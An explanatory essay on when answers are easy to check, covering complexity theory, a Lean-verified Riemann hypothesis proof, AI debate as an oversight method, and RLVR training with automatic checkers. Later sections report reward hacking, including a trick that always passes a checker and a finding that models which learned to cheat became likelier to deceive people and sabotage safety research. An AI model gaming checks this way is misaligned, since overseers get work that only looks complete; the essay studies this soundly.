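The other discovery, in November, was that a close relative of P versus NP has the answer most people expected. To calculate the *permanent* of a square table of numbers, you take every way of choosing one number from each row and column, multiply the numbers in each choice, and add up the products. If half of the products are subtracted instead of added, the result is the *determinant*, which a computer can find quickly by a well-known shortcut. Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the permanent has no such shortcut. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate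 it grows faster than any polynomial as the table gets larger. But P versus NP allows every kind of calculation, not just addition and multiplication, and is harder to settle.

A proof that P and NP are different would show that some cases of the friendship problem take too long to solve, but those might not be the cases that come up in real life. It also wouldn't settle whether factoring has a fast method, since factoring may have one even if the friendship problem doesn't. And if P and NP turned out to be equal, the fast method might take *n*¹⁰⁰ steps, which counts as polynomial but would be too slow to use.

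Mathematical proof is an example. Deciding whether a statement has a formal proof of at most a million lines is a problem in NP, with the proof as its certificate. If P equalled NP, a computer could in principle find any reasonably short proof efficiently. Fortnow points out in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that AI models now find important proofs without a general method like that. This doesn't contradict the theory, because a model can be good at finding proofs of the particular theorems mathematicians care about without being able to find every short proof.

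### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 the mathematician Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, a formula whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals 0) govern how the prime numbers are spread out. The zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on are easy to find. Riemann thought that all the others lie on the line of complex numbers with real part ½. He wrote that he had put the search for a proof aside "after some fleeting vain attempts" (quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*), and the problem stayed open for 167 years.

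On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It was about 17 million lines long, written in the formal language Lean. A person reading one line per second without sleeping would need more than six months to finish. Lean's community certified it the next day.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they had to establish: that the formal statement expressed the Riemann hypothesis correctly, that the code compiled, that its final theorem matched the formal statement exactly, and that each step followed by Lean's rules. These criteria came from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), posted nine days earlier. Only the first requires human judgement about what the mathematics means, and experts had done that work in advance. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in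 Lean* (2025) describes the project that wrote the statement, long before anyone had a proof of it.

The rest took little time. Andrew Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one program checked the whole proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on a machine running 64 processes. Another, written independently, took 28 minutes with 80 processes. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran separate checks at the University of Waterloo and found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length, which also passed Rubinstein's checks.

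All this relies on the checking programs being correct. Joachim Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that Lean is built around a small program called the kernel, which has to approve every proof. A mistake elsewhere in Lean can't make a false proof pass, but a mistake in the kernel could. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding such mistakes, and some people worried that a model might exploit one rather than write a real proof. So the community used several checkers written by different people, reasoning that they were unlikely to share a bug. Breitner's own checker comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound.

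People could trust the proof well before they could follow it, because a certificate can show that a theorem is true without giving readers much idea why. By 22 November, Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide in ordinary mathematical language with the help of three AI systems, but the guide still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove outright.

### When a claim covers every case

The Riemann hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. A single zero off the line would refute it, but checking individual zeros can't confirm it because there are infinitely many. A proof would make the claim checkable by covering all the zeros with a general argument. Without such an argument, a checker has to go through the cases one at a time.

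In chess, the cases to check multiply quickly. Suppose White claims to have a mate in three, meaning that White can force checkmate by the third move, whatever Black plays. For this claim to be quick to check, White needs to supply a complete plan with an answer to each possible reply by Black, rather than just the first move.

Suppose each player always has 30 legal moves. Black replies twice before the mate, so someone checking the plan has to follow 30², or 900, lines of play. Someone searching without a plan has to consider 30 options for each of White's three moves and Black's two replies, which makes 30⁵, or about 24 million, lines. Each further move by White adds another reply by Black, so it multiplies the number of lines to check by 30 and the number to search by 900.

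| Length of the mate | Lines to check, given a full plan | Lines in a blind search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 moves | 30 | 27,000 |
| 3 moves | 900 | 24 million |
| 4 moves | 27,000 | 22 billion |
| 10 moves | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁸ |

A computer that handled 100 million lines per second would need a little over two days to check the plan for a ten-move mate, and nearly four trillion years to find it by blind search. Checking is still far easier than finding, but it is no longer quick, and the plan is too long for anyone to write out. Real positions usually have fewer lines to check, because a player in check often has only two or three legal replies.

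In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that deciding who can force a win in generalised chess, played on larger and larger boards with extra pieces to match, is *EXPTIME-complete*. This means the problem is at least as hard as any question a computer can answer in exponential time. Some of those questions are known to need exponential time, so generalised chess has no fast general method. Nobody has proved this about the friendship problem. Most experts also think that some forced wins in generalised chess have no short certificate.

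Claims that something holds "for every" case also come up in practical work. A program that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible pairs of inputs, and testing a billion pairs per second would take nearly 600 years. Programmers instead either prove that the method works for all inputs or test a sample and accept some risk. The claim that a company's plan will succeed however its rivals respond has the same form, but there is no complete list of possible responses to check.

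### Is checking easier in general?

NP contains only questions whose answers are easy to check. For this reason, John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), argues that examples such as passwords and equations support only the claim that checking an answer is easier than producing one *when checking is easy*. People often cite these examples as evidence that checking is easier in general, which he considers the wrong lesson to take from NP.

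Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, or eventually stops. This is easy to do, since a program that prints "hello" and stops will work. Checking an answer is impossible in general, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. For example, a program could search for a zero off Riemann's line and stop if it found one. Until November 2026, nobody could have said whether that program would stop.

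Several commenters replied that people don't delegate work this way. If I ask for a program that halts and get one I can't follow, I can send it back and ask for a simpler one. One commenter compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take delicate instruments, but the customer can say "make it taller". The customer only needs to recognise some good answers and doesn't have to decide every borderline case.

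Others pointed out that the example leaves out the certificate. A programmer who knows why a program halts can explain why, and the customer then only has to check the explanation. Another commenter's example is similar. Anyone can multiply two primes, but someone given only the product, such as 8051, has to factor it to confirm that it is the product of exactly two primes. Including the factors removes most of the difficulty.

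*Rethinking Verifiability* explains that the problem and the answer already determine whether the answer is right, but such extra information can spare the checker a long calculation. The essay also gives a reason to take Wentworth's side seriously. A program that recognises every right answer can be turned into one that finds them by adding a search, though the search may be very slow. The reverse doesn't work, because a program that reliably produces *some* right answers may be unable to recognise the others.

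Wentworth replied that the real difficulty comes from an adversary, someone who is trying to get bad work accepted. Sending work back helps little if the adversary designs the next version to look simple while still hiding the flaw. The checker then needs a method that works against every trick, which is again a "for every" problem. In software, for instance, the defender has to look everywhere because an attacker needs to hide only one security hole.

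The commenter with the sand pile agreed that holes are hard to find, but said they are usually easy to confirm once somebody points them out. If AI systems can point them out, people don't need to find the holes themselves. Another reader objected that fixing reported holes never shows that none are left, which is what the customer wants to know.

They also disagreed about whether some flaws are hard to recognise even after someone points them out. The commenter asked for an example from software. Wentworth answered that such flaws would mostly go unnoticed, so a lack of examples is weak evidence against their existence, and suggested that unreliable juries show people failing to recognise a good objection when they hear one. Another reader doubted that this was the main reason juries go wrong.

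I agree with Wentworth about the slogan and with the critics about the halting example, which has little bearing on work done by someone willing to explain it. The adversary is the harder problem, but the customer can sometimes avoid it by changing the task. One commenter mentioned websites that don't let visitors post raw HTML, the code that web pages are made of, because harmful code is hard to tell from harmless code. Instead, the sites accept a simpler format that can't express the harmful commands.

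### Letting two AIs argue

Another way to handle an adversary is to set a second one against it. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers, each trying to win, before a judge who knows less than either of them.

In the mate-in-three example, a second player who thinks the mate fails chooses Black's replies, so the judge watches a single line of five moves instead of following 900 lines. A sound plan wins whatever Black plays, and if the plan is unsound, a strong enough opponent will find the reply that escapes. For a ten-move mate, the judge watches 19 moves instead of checking 20 trillion lines.

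Irving and colleagues showed that the same idea applies much more widely. A judge with limited time who hears one side can reliably settle questions in NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Most experts believe this class is far larger than NP.

In a small experiment, the debaters took turns showing a judge pixels from an image of a handwritten digit. When the judge saw only six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. But the debaters could reveal only real pixels, so unlike debaters who use words, they could not lie about the evidence.

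The guarantee also assumes perfect play, which may take an impossible amount of computing. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed this in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). In the simplest version of their scheme, one debater writes out a long calculation, the other disputes one step, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs only about as much computing as the calculation itself, even if the dishonest one has far more.

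This works when the honest debater can find the wrong step. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described what happens when it can't, which is known as the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime. It splits this into a thousand smaller claims, each that the number has no factor in a particular range. The number is the product of two huge primes, so one of the smaller claims is false. Neither debater can tell which, so the honest one knows there is an error but can't show the judge where it is.

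With factoring, the judge could solve this problem by running a quick test that can show a number has factors without finding them. In other subjects, the honest debater may have no such test to offer. The judge then can't tell a false argument with a hidden error from a sound but very long one.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras offered a partial answer in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, still breaks the claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each smaller claim is to be true, rather than find the error. The prover then picks an estimate to dispute and says whether it is too high or too low.

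In the factoring example, the estimator can give each of the thousand ranges a 99.9 percent chance of containing no factor. With those estimates, we should expect about one error among the thousand ranges, which is enough to cast doubt on the whole claim. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't pick out an estimate that is badly wrong, and it no longer benefits from an argument whose error it can't find itself.

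Some true claims may fail as well. An estimator could also give 99.9 percent to each step of a sound thousand-step proof, and the conclusion would look just as doubtful. The guarantee therefore covers only claims with a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion hardly changes when the estimates for its steps shift a little. An argument that rests on several independent lines of evidence may be stable, but a long chain in which every step is essential may not be. The theory also assumes that the judge answers the smallest questions correctly, which is a problem for many kinds of reasoning.

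### Reasons that faster computers can't remove

Some claims are hard to check because the outcome lies far in the future. Finland has built a store for spent nuclear fuel about 400 metres underground, where copper canisters are supposed to contain the waste for around 100,000 years. Engineers can only test samples for a few years and extrapolate, which leaves room for dispute. Researchers in Stockholm reported signs that copper corrodes even in water without oxygen, but others who repeated the work did not find the effect. More computing power might improve the extrapolation, but it can't replace observing the canisters over that time.

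In other cases the outcome arrives on time but is a poor guide to whether the reasoning was good, sometimes because of noise. A fund manager with a 55 percent chance of beating the market each year has real skill, but distinguishing that skill from luck with the usual level of confidence would take about 400 years of results.

Evidence can also mislead because of a *confounder*, a hidden difference between the groups being compared. In a 1986 British study of kidney stone treatments, a newer, less invasive method looked better than open surgery, succeeding in 83 percent of cases compared with 78 percent. But surgeons had used open surgery mostly for large stones, which are harder to treat. Open surgery had a higher success rate for both small stones (93 percent to 87) and large ones (73 percent to 69). An automatic checker that compared the overall success rates would have rewarded the wrong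 choice. Randomly assigning patients to treatments would remove the problem, but nobody can randomly assign countries to wars or founders to companies.

A task can also be hard to check because nobody has said what a good answer needs. Someone who asks for a best man's speech might specify five minutes and a few jokes. A draft could meet both conditions and still be unsuitable because it mentions the groom's former fiancée. The person who asked would notice this at once but hadn't thought to forbid it. They can judge a draft reliably but have trouble stating all their criteria in advance. Writing down more criteria helps, though people often discover what they want only when they see a draft that lacks it.

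Disputed standards are different, because asking more people produces more answers. The economist Amartya Sen imagined three children quarrelling over a flute. One is the only child who can play it, one is poor and has no other toys, and one made it. All three agree on these facts but disagree about whether the flute should go to the child who would use it best, the child who has least or the child who made it. A checker could apply any of these rules perfectly, but somebody would first have to choose one, which is what the children are arguing about. Many philosophical questions also depend on a disputed choice of standard.

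## How a model learns from an automatic checker

Where people agree on a standard and a program can apply it, a model can learn by practising. In RLVR, one round of practice goes like this:

1. The training program picks a problem that comes with a checker, such as a competition problem whose answer is 204.
2. The model writes several attempts, which differ because it chooses each token partly at random.
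3. The checker gives each attempt a score of 1 if the final answer is 204 and 0 if it isn't.
4. The program compares each score with the group's average.
5. It adjusts the model's weights so that better-than-average attempts become more likely and the others less likely.

The result of step 4 is the attempt's *advantage*. A popular way to calculate it is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeek-R1* used. For attempt *i* in a group of *G* attempts with scores *r*₁ to *r*_G, the formula is

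A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores in the group vary.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. Rare successes get the largest push:

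| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a correct solution contains a mistake in line 3 that the model fixes in line 9, training makes the mistake more likely too. Only comparing many attempts corrects for this.

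GRPO also limits how much the model can change. Once an attempt's probability has changed by more than a set factor, changing it further in the same direction no longer improves the training objective. A separate penalty increases as the model diverges from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the model could still change a great deal over the whole run.

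Some tasks need a score with more than one part. DeepSeek added a score for the right format to the score for the right answer. For chess, *The Weight of Silence* instead gives illegal moves the minimum score and scores only legal moves for quality, so legality and quality don't compete.

### Why the model needs some success to begin with

If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO called DAPO, which keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong attempt.

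For this reason, most groups are useless on hard problems. If the model solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that a group of eight attempts contains a success is 1 − (1 − p)⁸. This is about 8 percent when the success rate is 1 percent, and under 1 percent when it is 0.1 percent. A model with a 1 percent success rate would need 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success.

A model needs both an accurate checker and problems that it can already solve some of the time. Developers can make early success more likely by starting with easier problems, giving partial credit, or first training the model to imitate good solutions.

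### From school mathematics to office software

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO. The usual method before it, called PPO, trains a second network to predict how well an attempt will score, then compares the real score with that prediction. The second network is often about as large as the model, so GRPO saves a lot of memory and computing power by using the group's average score instead. The prediction is also hard to make, because a model may change its approach halfway through an attempt. With GRPO, a model with 7 billion parameters (weights) improved from 82.9 to 88.2 percent on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on the harder MATH set.

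The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training the open language model Tulu 3. The project used PPO and about 30,000 prompts with checkers. Some were mathematics problems, and others were instructions with a condition that a program could test, such as a word limit. A correct response earned 10 points and any other response earned 0. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3 to 87.6 percent on GSM8K, while the 70-billion version stayed at 93.5 percent, probably because it had little room to improve. The team also tried adding a reward model's score to the checker's, but the results were noisier.

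These gains were modest, but in January 2025 DeepSeek showed that the method could produce much larger ones. Its R1-Zero model went straight from pre-training to RLVR without any human examples of reasoning, and reached the 77.9 percent on the 2024 AIME mentioned earlier. Its accuracy rose to 86.7 percent when DeepSeek combined the answers from repeated attempts. During training, the model's solutions grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. It also suddenly began to use "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step.

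R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the main R1 model, DeepSeek began with a few thousand readable examples and then alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning. The first intermediate version scored only 59.0 percent on the AIME, which DeepSeek attributed to the small number of examples. The final version scored 79.8 percent.

By 2026, developers were using RLVR to train agents, which act over many turns, as well as models that write a single answer. An agent might make dozens of searches, clicks or code edits before the checker tests the result. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes this training and releases practice environments with checkers, along with a small model for others to train in them. Training doesn't always require large computers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) taught a model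 with only 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions using a search tool, and Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes many runs on one or a few graphics processors. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), the main obstacle is often checking what an agent did rather than the agent's ability.

Longer attempts also require changes to the formula. Suppose one agent succeeds in 10 steps and another fails after 30. If both attempts count equally, the average is 0.5. Each step of the success then gets +0.5 and each step of the failure gets −0.5, so the failure has three times as much influence. Tencent's *UI-Mate* (2026), an agent that operates ordinary computer programs, weights each attempt by its length. The average becomes 10/40, or 0.25, and the advantages become +0.75 and −0.25 per step, so the two attempts have equal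 influence. UI-Mate also skips the division by the standard deviation, because dividing magnifies small differences when nearly all the attempts end the same way.

### Making tasks checkable in advance

**Answer keys.** DeepSeek trained R1 on 26,000 mathematics problems with known answers and 22,000 multiple-choice science questions. It left out proofs because they were too hard to check. Multiple-choice answers are easy to check, but a model can get them right by guessing. If it guesses at random eight times on a question with four options, it has about a 90 percent chance of being right at least once, and training rewards the lucky guess as if it were good reasoning.

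**Test suites.** For programming, DeepSeek collected more than 7,600 problems from two competition websites that keep their tests private. It had an older model write programs to generate test inputs. It then threw out any test that a correct past submission from a person failed, and from the rest it chose tests that incorrect ones failed. For other tasks, it used real bug reports from the code-sharing site GitHub and checked repairs with the software's own tests.

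A language model can translate many theorems into Lean, which makes their proofs checkable. Google DeepMind used this approach at large scale for AlphaProof, which helped the company reach a silver-medal score at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The translation may be wrong. For example, a model translating "every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes" might leave out "greater than 2". This turns a famous open problem into a statement that is trivially false, because 2 is not the sum of two primes. Disproving that statement doesn't answer the original question, but the model can still practise on the mistranslated version, because Lean checks the disproof just as reliably.

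In software environments, the model attempts a task such as sorting a spreadsheet of invoices by date and saving it as a PDF, and the checker then inspects the state of the computer. UI-Mate requires the checker to give the starting state a score of 0 and a finished reference state a score of 1. This rules out tasks that are already complete and checkers that reject even the reference solution.

A poor checker can meet both conditions. One that only looks for a file with the right name, for example, will also accept an empty PDF. The developers therefore also test that each checker rejects a plausible mistake, such as invoices sorted by amount, and accepts a correct result that was reached or arranged differently. They also have one AI system build the environment and the reference solution while another writes the checker from the task description.

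On a test of 100 long office tasks, UI-Mate fully completed 41.0 percent, compared with 23.3 percent for the model it started from. Some of that gain came from imitating recordings of successful attempts before reinforcement learning. Two months earlier, Patel had expected this kind of automated construction to speed up progress in computer use.

**Generated puzzles.** A program can also produce new problems without limit. He, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *RESYN*, gave a language model about 100 topics and had it write small Python programs, each of which generates puzzles of one type and checks the answers. One type asks for the cheapest route from the top left of a grid to the bottom right, moving only right or down:

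| | | | |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 |

Always stepping to the neighbour with the lower number gives a total of 25, but going down the left side and along the bottom gives 24. A short program finds the minimum immediately, while a language model reasoning in words has to plan ahead.

The team kept 418 types of puzzle, after removing those that were badly specified or did not get harder when the difficulty setting went up. Training on 16,000 puzzles raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 reasoning tasks, from 65.9 to 75.2 percent, a relative gain of 14 percent. When the team used answers written by a language model instead of checkers written in code, the gain was only 4 percent. The language model could write a correct checker for some puzzles that it could not reliably solve.

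**Resolved forecasts.** Nobody can check a forecast on the day it is made, but a model can practise on past events that happened after its training text ends, as long as it can't look up the results. A common scoring rule is 1 − (p − o)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.91 if the event happens and 0.51 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 70 percent expects to score 0.79 by forecasting 70 percent, but only 0.70 by claiming to be certain the event will happen.

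A single result is noisy feedback, though. If the event happens, the most confident of eight forecasts scores best even if it was overconfident, so the model has to practise on many questions. This method lets a model practise predicting elections but not winning them, because a campaign still can't be rerun.

### Does this training add new ability?

If a model learns only from problems it sometimes solves, RLVR might just make it more reliable at things it could already do. If so, practice could not teach it a skill that pre-training had left out, which would matter for the wider disagreement about checkability.

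Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. They compared models before and after RLVR in mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original, or base, models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

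An example shows how training can have both effects. Suppose a model solves problem A in 30 percent of its attempts and problem B in 1 percent. With 256 attempts, it will almost certainly solve A and has a 92 percent chance of solving B. Now suppose training raises A to 90 percent and lowers B to 0.1 percent. The average success rate on the first attempt rises from about 15 to 45 percent, but the chance of solving B in 256 attempts falls to 23 percent.

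Guessing probably doesn't explain the base models' correct answers. Yue and colleagues read the successful solutions to the GSM8K problems that were hardest for the models. The base model solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one solution used correct reasoning. The same pattern appeared in programming as in mathematics, and passing a full set of programming tests by luck is very hard. The base models also assigned high probability to the trained models' solutions, which suggests that the base models could have written them too.

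By contrast, the team found that *distillation*, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions, expanded the range of problems the model could solve. The distilled model they tested had learned from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that had itself been trained with RLVR.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reply that the test hides new ability. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256. More practice on that problem can hardly improve its pass@256 score, but it can make the model's answers less varied and lower its score on other problems. In their experiment, between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, first-attempt accuracy on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2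 to 70.6 percent.

Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Part of this could be chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60 percent chance of failing it 256 times in a row.

Chen and colleagues found stronger evidence by training the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Ordinary GRPO would learn nothing from these problems, because it compares each attempt's score to the rest of its group and all the scores were the same. The researchers instead gave each wrong attempt a fixed score of −1, so training made those answers less likely and others more likely. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's level on two hard benchmarks.

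They developed this into a method that concentrates on unsolved problems. On the 2025 AIME, which has only 30 problems, the method raised pass@256 from 53.3 to 63.3 percent, a gain of three problems, while ordinary GRPO lowered it to 46.7 percent. On the other three benchmarks, the new method matched the base model or beat it by less than half a percentage point. These results show that RLVR need not narrow the range of problems a model can solve, but they are weaker evidence that RLVR widens it.

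Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, got similar results with a 3-billion-parameter model. They trained copies of it on easy problems, hard problems or both, and then gave each copy 128 attempts at three benchmarks:

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
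| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

The harm from easy problems is clearer than the benefit from hard ones. When the team trained the model on hard problems for four times as long, it solved more and more of the problems that the base model had never solved. But it also lost the ability to solve easier ones, and its overall score fell.

Nguyen and colleagues think this explains why studies disagree. On unfamiliar puzzles, a base model has few skills to lose, so new ones show up in the total. In mathematics it starts with many, and losing some of them can hide the gains. They saw the same forgetting in a small image-recognition network that had been trained on some handwritten digits far more often than others before reinforcement learning. A network that started from random weights did not lose coverage.

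The order of training may also matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a partly pre-trained model and improved its results both with one attempt per question and with 32. The paper suggests that other studies see less new ability because their models had already learned from worked solutions to the same questions. But 32 attempts is a weaker test than 256, since Yue and colleagues' base models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up with the trained ones.

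Studies of the models' internals give the sceptics some support. Nguyen and colleagues found that RLVR changed several models so little that a straight-line extrapolation from the starting weights closely predicted their behaviour. This did not hold for models trained by imitation. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that the training changed which answers a model gave but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally. Chen and colleagues found that base models scored higher when the checker was less strict about where the answer appeared, so RLVR partly teaches models how to present an answer, and some of the improvement may not come from better reasoning.

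The sceptics are probably right about short training runs on familiar mathematics. But on longer tasks, better reliability can amount to a new ability. Suppose a job has 100 steps, all of which must go right. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time would finish the job about once in five billion attempts. If training raised that 80 percent to 99 percent, the model would finish 37 percent of the time, without learning any new kind of step. Tests on short competition problems would show little of this gain. These tests also involve models with at most 32 billion parameters, while the leading companies train much larger models for much longer.

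## Does passing the check mean the work is right?

A checker can work exactly as designed and still accept bad work, because its test covers less than people care about. A spelling checker that looks up each word in a dictionary accepts "Their going too the shop" because every word is in the dictionary. Programs that grade software and mathematics can have the same weakness. This matters for RLVR, which treats a pass as a sign of good work, and it matters most where right answers are rare.

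### When most passes are wrong

Suppose a checker accepts 95 percent of right answers and only 10 percent of wrong ones. Now give it a hard problem, on which 2 percent of a model's attempts are right:

| | Attempts | Accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 200 | 190 |
| Wrong | 9,800 | 980 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,170 |

Of the 1,170 accepted answers, only 190, or about 16 percent, are right. Doctors run into the same problem when they screen the public for a rare disease. Most positive results are false alarms because nearly everyone they test is healthy.

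On an easier problem, where half the attempts are right, about 90 percent of the answers this checker passes would be right. To do as well on the hard problem, it could accept only about 1 in 460 wrong answers, instead of 1 in 10. So a checker that developers trust on today's problems may become unreliable when they use it unchanged on harder ones.

### Why training can still work

About five in six of the rewarded attempts in this example are wrong, so one might expect training to make the model worse. It usually doesn't, because RLVR compares each attempt with the average of its group. Let *q* be the share of attempts that are right, *T* the true-pass rate (0.95 here) and *F* the false-pass rate (0.10). The average score is

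m = qT + (1 − q)F

Right attempts score *T* on average and wrong ones score *F*. Subtracting the overall average gives

right attempts: T − m = (1 − q)(T − F)

wrong attempts: F − m = −q(T − F)

Whenever *T* is larger than *F*, right attempts do better than average and wrong ones do worse, so training shifts the model towards right answers. In the example, the average, *m*, is 0.117. Right attempts beat it by 0.833 on average, and wrong ones fall short by 0.017. Training makes the 980 wrong answers that passed the check more likely, but it makes the other 8,820 wrong answers less likely, and the second effect is slightly larger.

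Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this implies for a whole training run. In their simplified model of GRPO, the share of wrong answers, *p*, changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

Here *J* is *T* − *F*, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and η sets the speed of learning. Only *J* can change sign, so it decides the direction of learning. Wrong answers die out if *J* is positive and take over if it is negative. If *J* is zero, the model learns nothing. As long as *J* is positive, a noisy checker slows training but doesn't change where it ends up, which the researchers call "rate, not fate". With *J* at 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect checker.

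They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python, using a checker with errors added at chosen rates. Accuracy on problems outside the training set rose when *J* was positive and fell when *J* was negative, as the equation predicts.

False fails are the more harmful mistake late in training. Ten times as much training eventually cuts the number of wrong answers to a hundredth if the checker never rejects a right answer, but only to a tenth if it sometimes does. This is because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores. When nearly every attempt passes, the scores vary little, so a single failure gets a large push. If right answers sometimes fail too, the scores vary more and a wrong answer gets a smaller push.

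### A flaw that works every time

This reassuring result assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing the check. Suppose one wrong attempt in ten uses a trick that always passes, and all the other wrong attempts fail. The false-pass rate is still 10 percent, but the trick passes more often than a right answer does, so training favours the trick.

An exaggerated form of training makes the difference easy to see. In the table below, each round's attempts have the same mix of right and wrong answers as the passes from the round before:

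| Round | Right answers if errors are random | Right answers if one trick always passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| 2 | 64.8% | 15.6% |
| 3 | 94.6% | 14.9% |

After the first round, every wrong attempt in the right-hand column uses the trick. The false-pass rate has risen from 10 to 100 percent, and *J* has fallen from 0.85 to −0.05. A developer who measured only the checker's two error rates before training would have found no difference between the two cases. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that error rates may drift as a model learns, and that their equation gives only the direction at each moment. Their experiment used artificial errors at fixed rates, so it doesn't test a flaw that a model can discover and repeat.

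*Reward hacking* means scoring well by exploiting such a flaw instead of doing the task. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that AI developers have to design training tasks carefully to prevent it. Joseph Rogero of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reviews the recent evidence in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat in training also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research.

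The most successful remedy in Rogero's review is to tell the model during training that exploiting the checker is allowed, so that a model that does it is still following instructions. Researchers don't fully understand why this helps, and it has known gaps. Even with this remedy, a model that exploits the checker still hasn't done the work.

### Code that passes its tests

In software, researchers can compare the checker's result with the judgment of a project's *maintainers*, the people who decide which changes to merge into the code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported a small comparison of this kind in its *Research Update* (August 2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. In 38 percent of attempts, it passed the hidden tests that human developers had written for their own solutions.

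METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand and judged that none were ready to merge. Of the four that had passed the tests, one had a fault in its main function, three had poor documentation, and none included adequate tests of its own. The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a passing attempt, about a third of the time the original developers took to do the whole task. Four attempts are too few to give a reliable rate, and the reviewers weren't maintainers of the projects.

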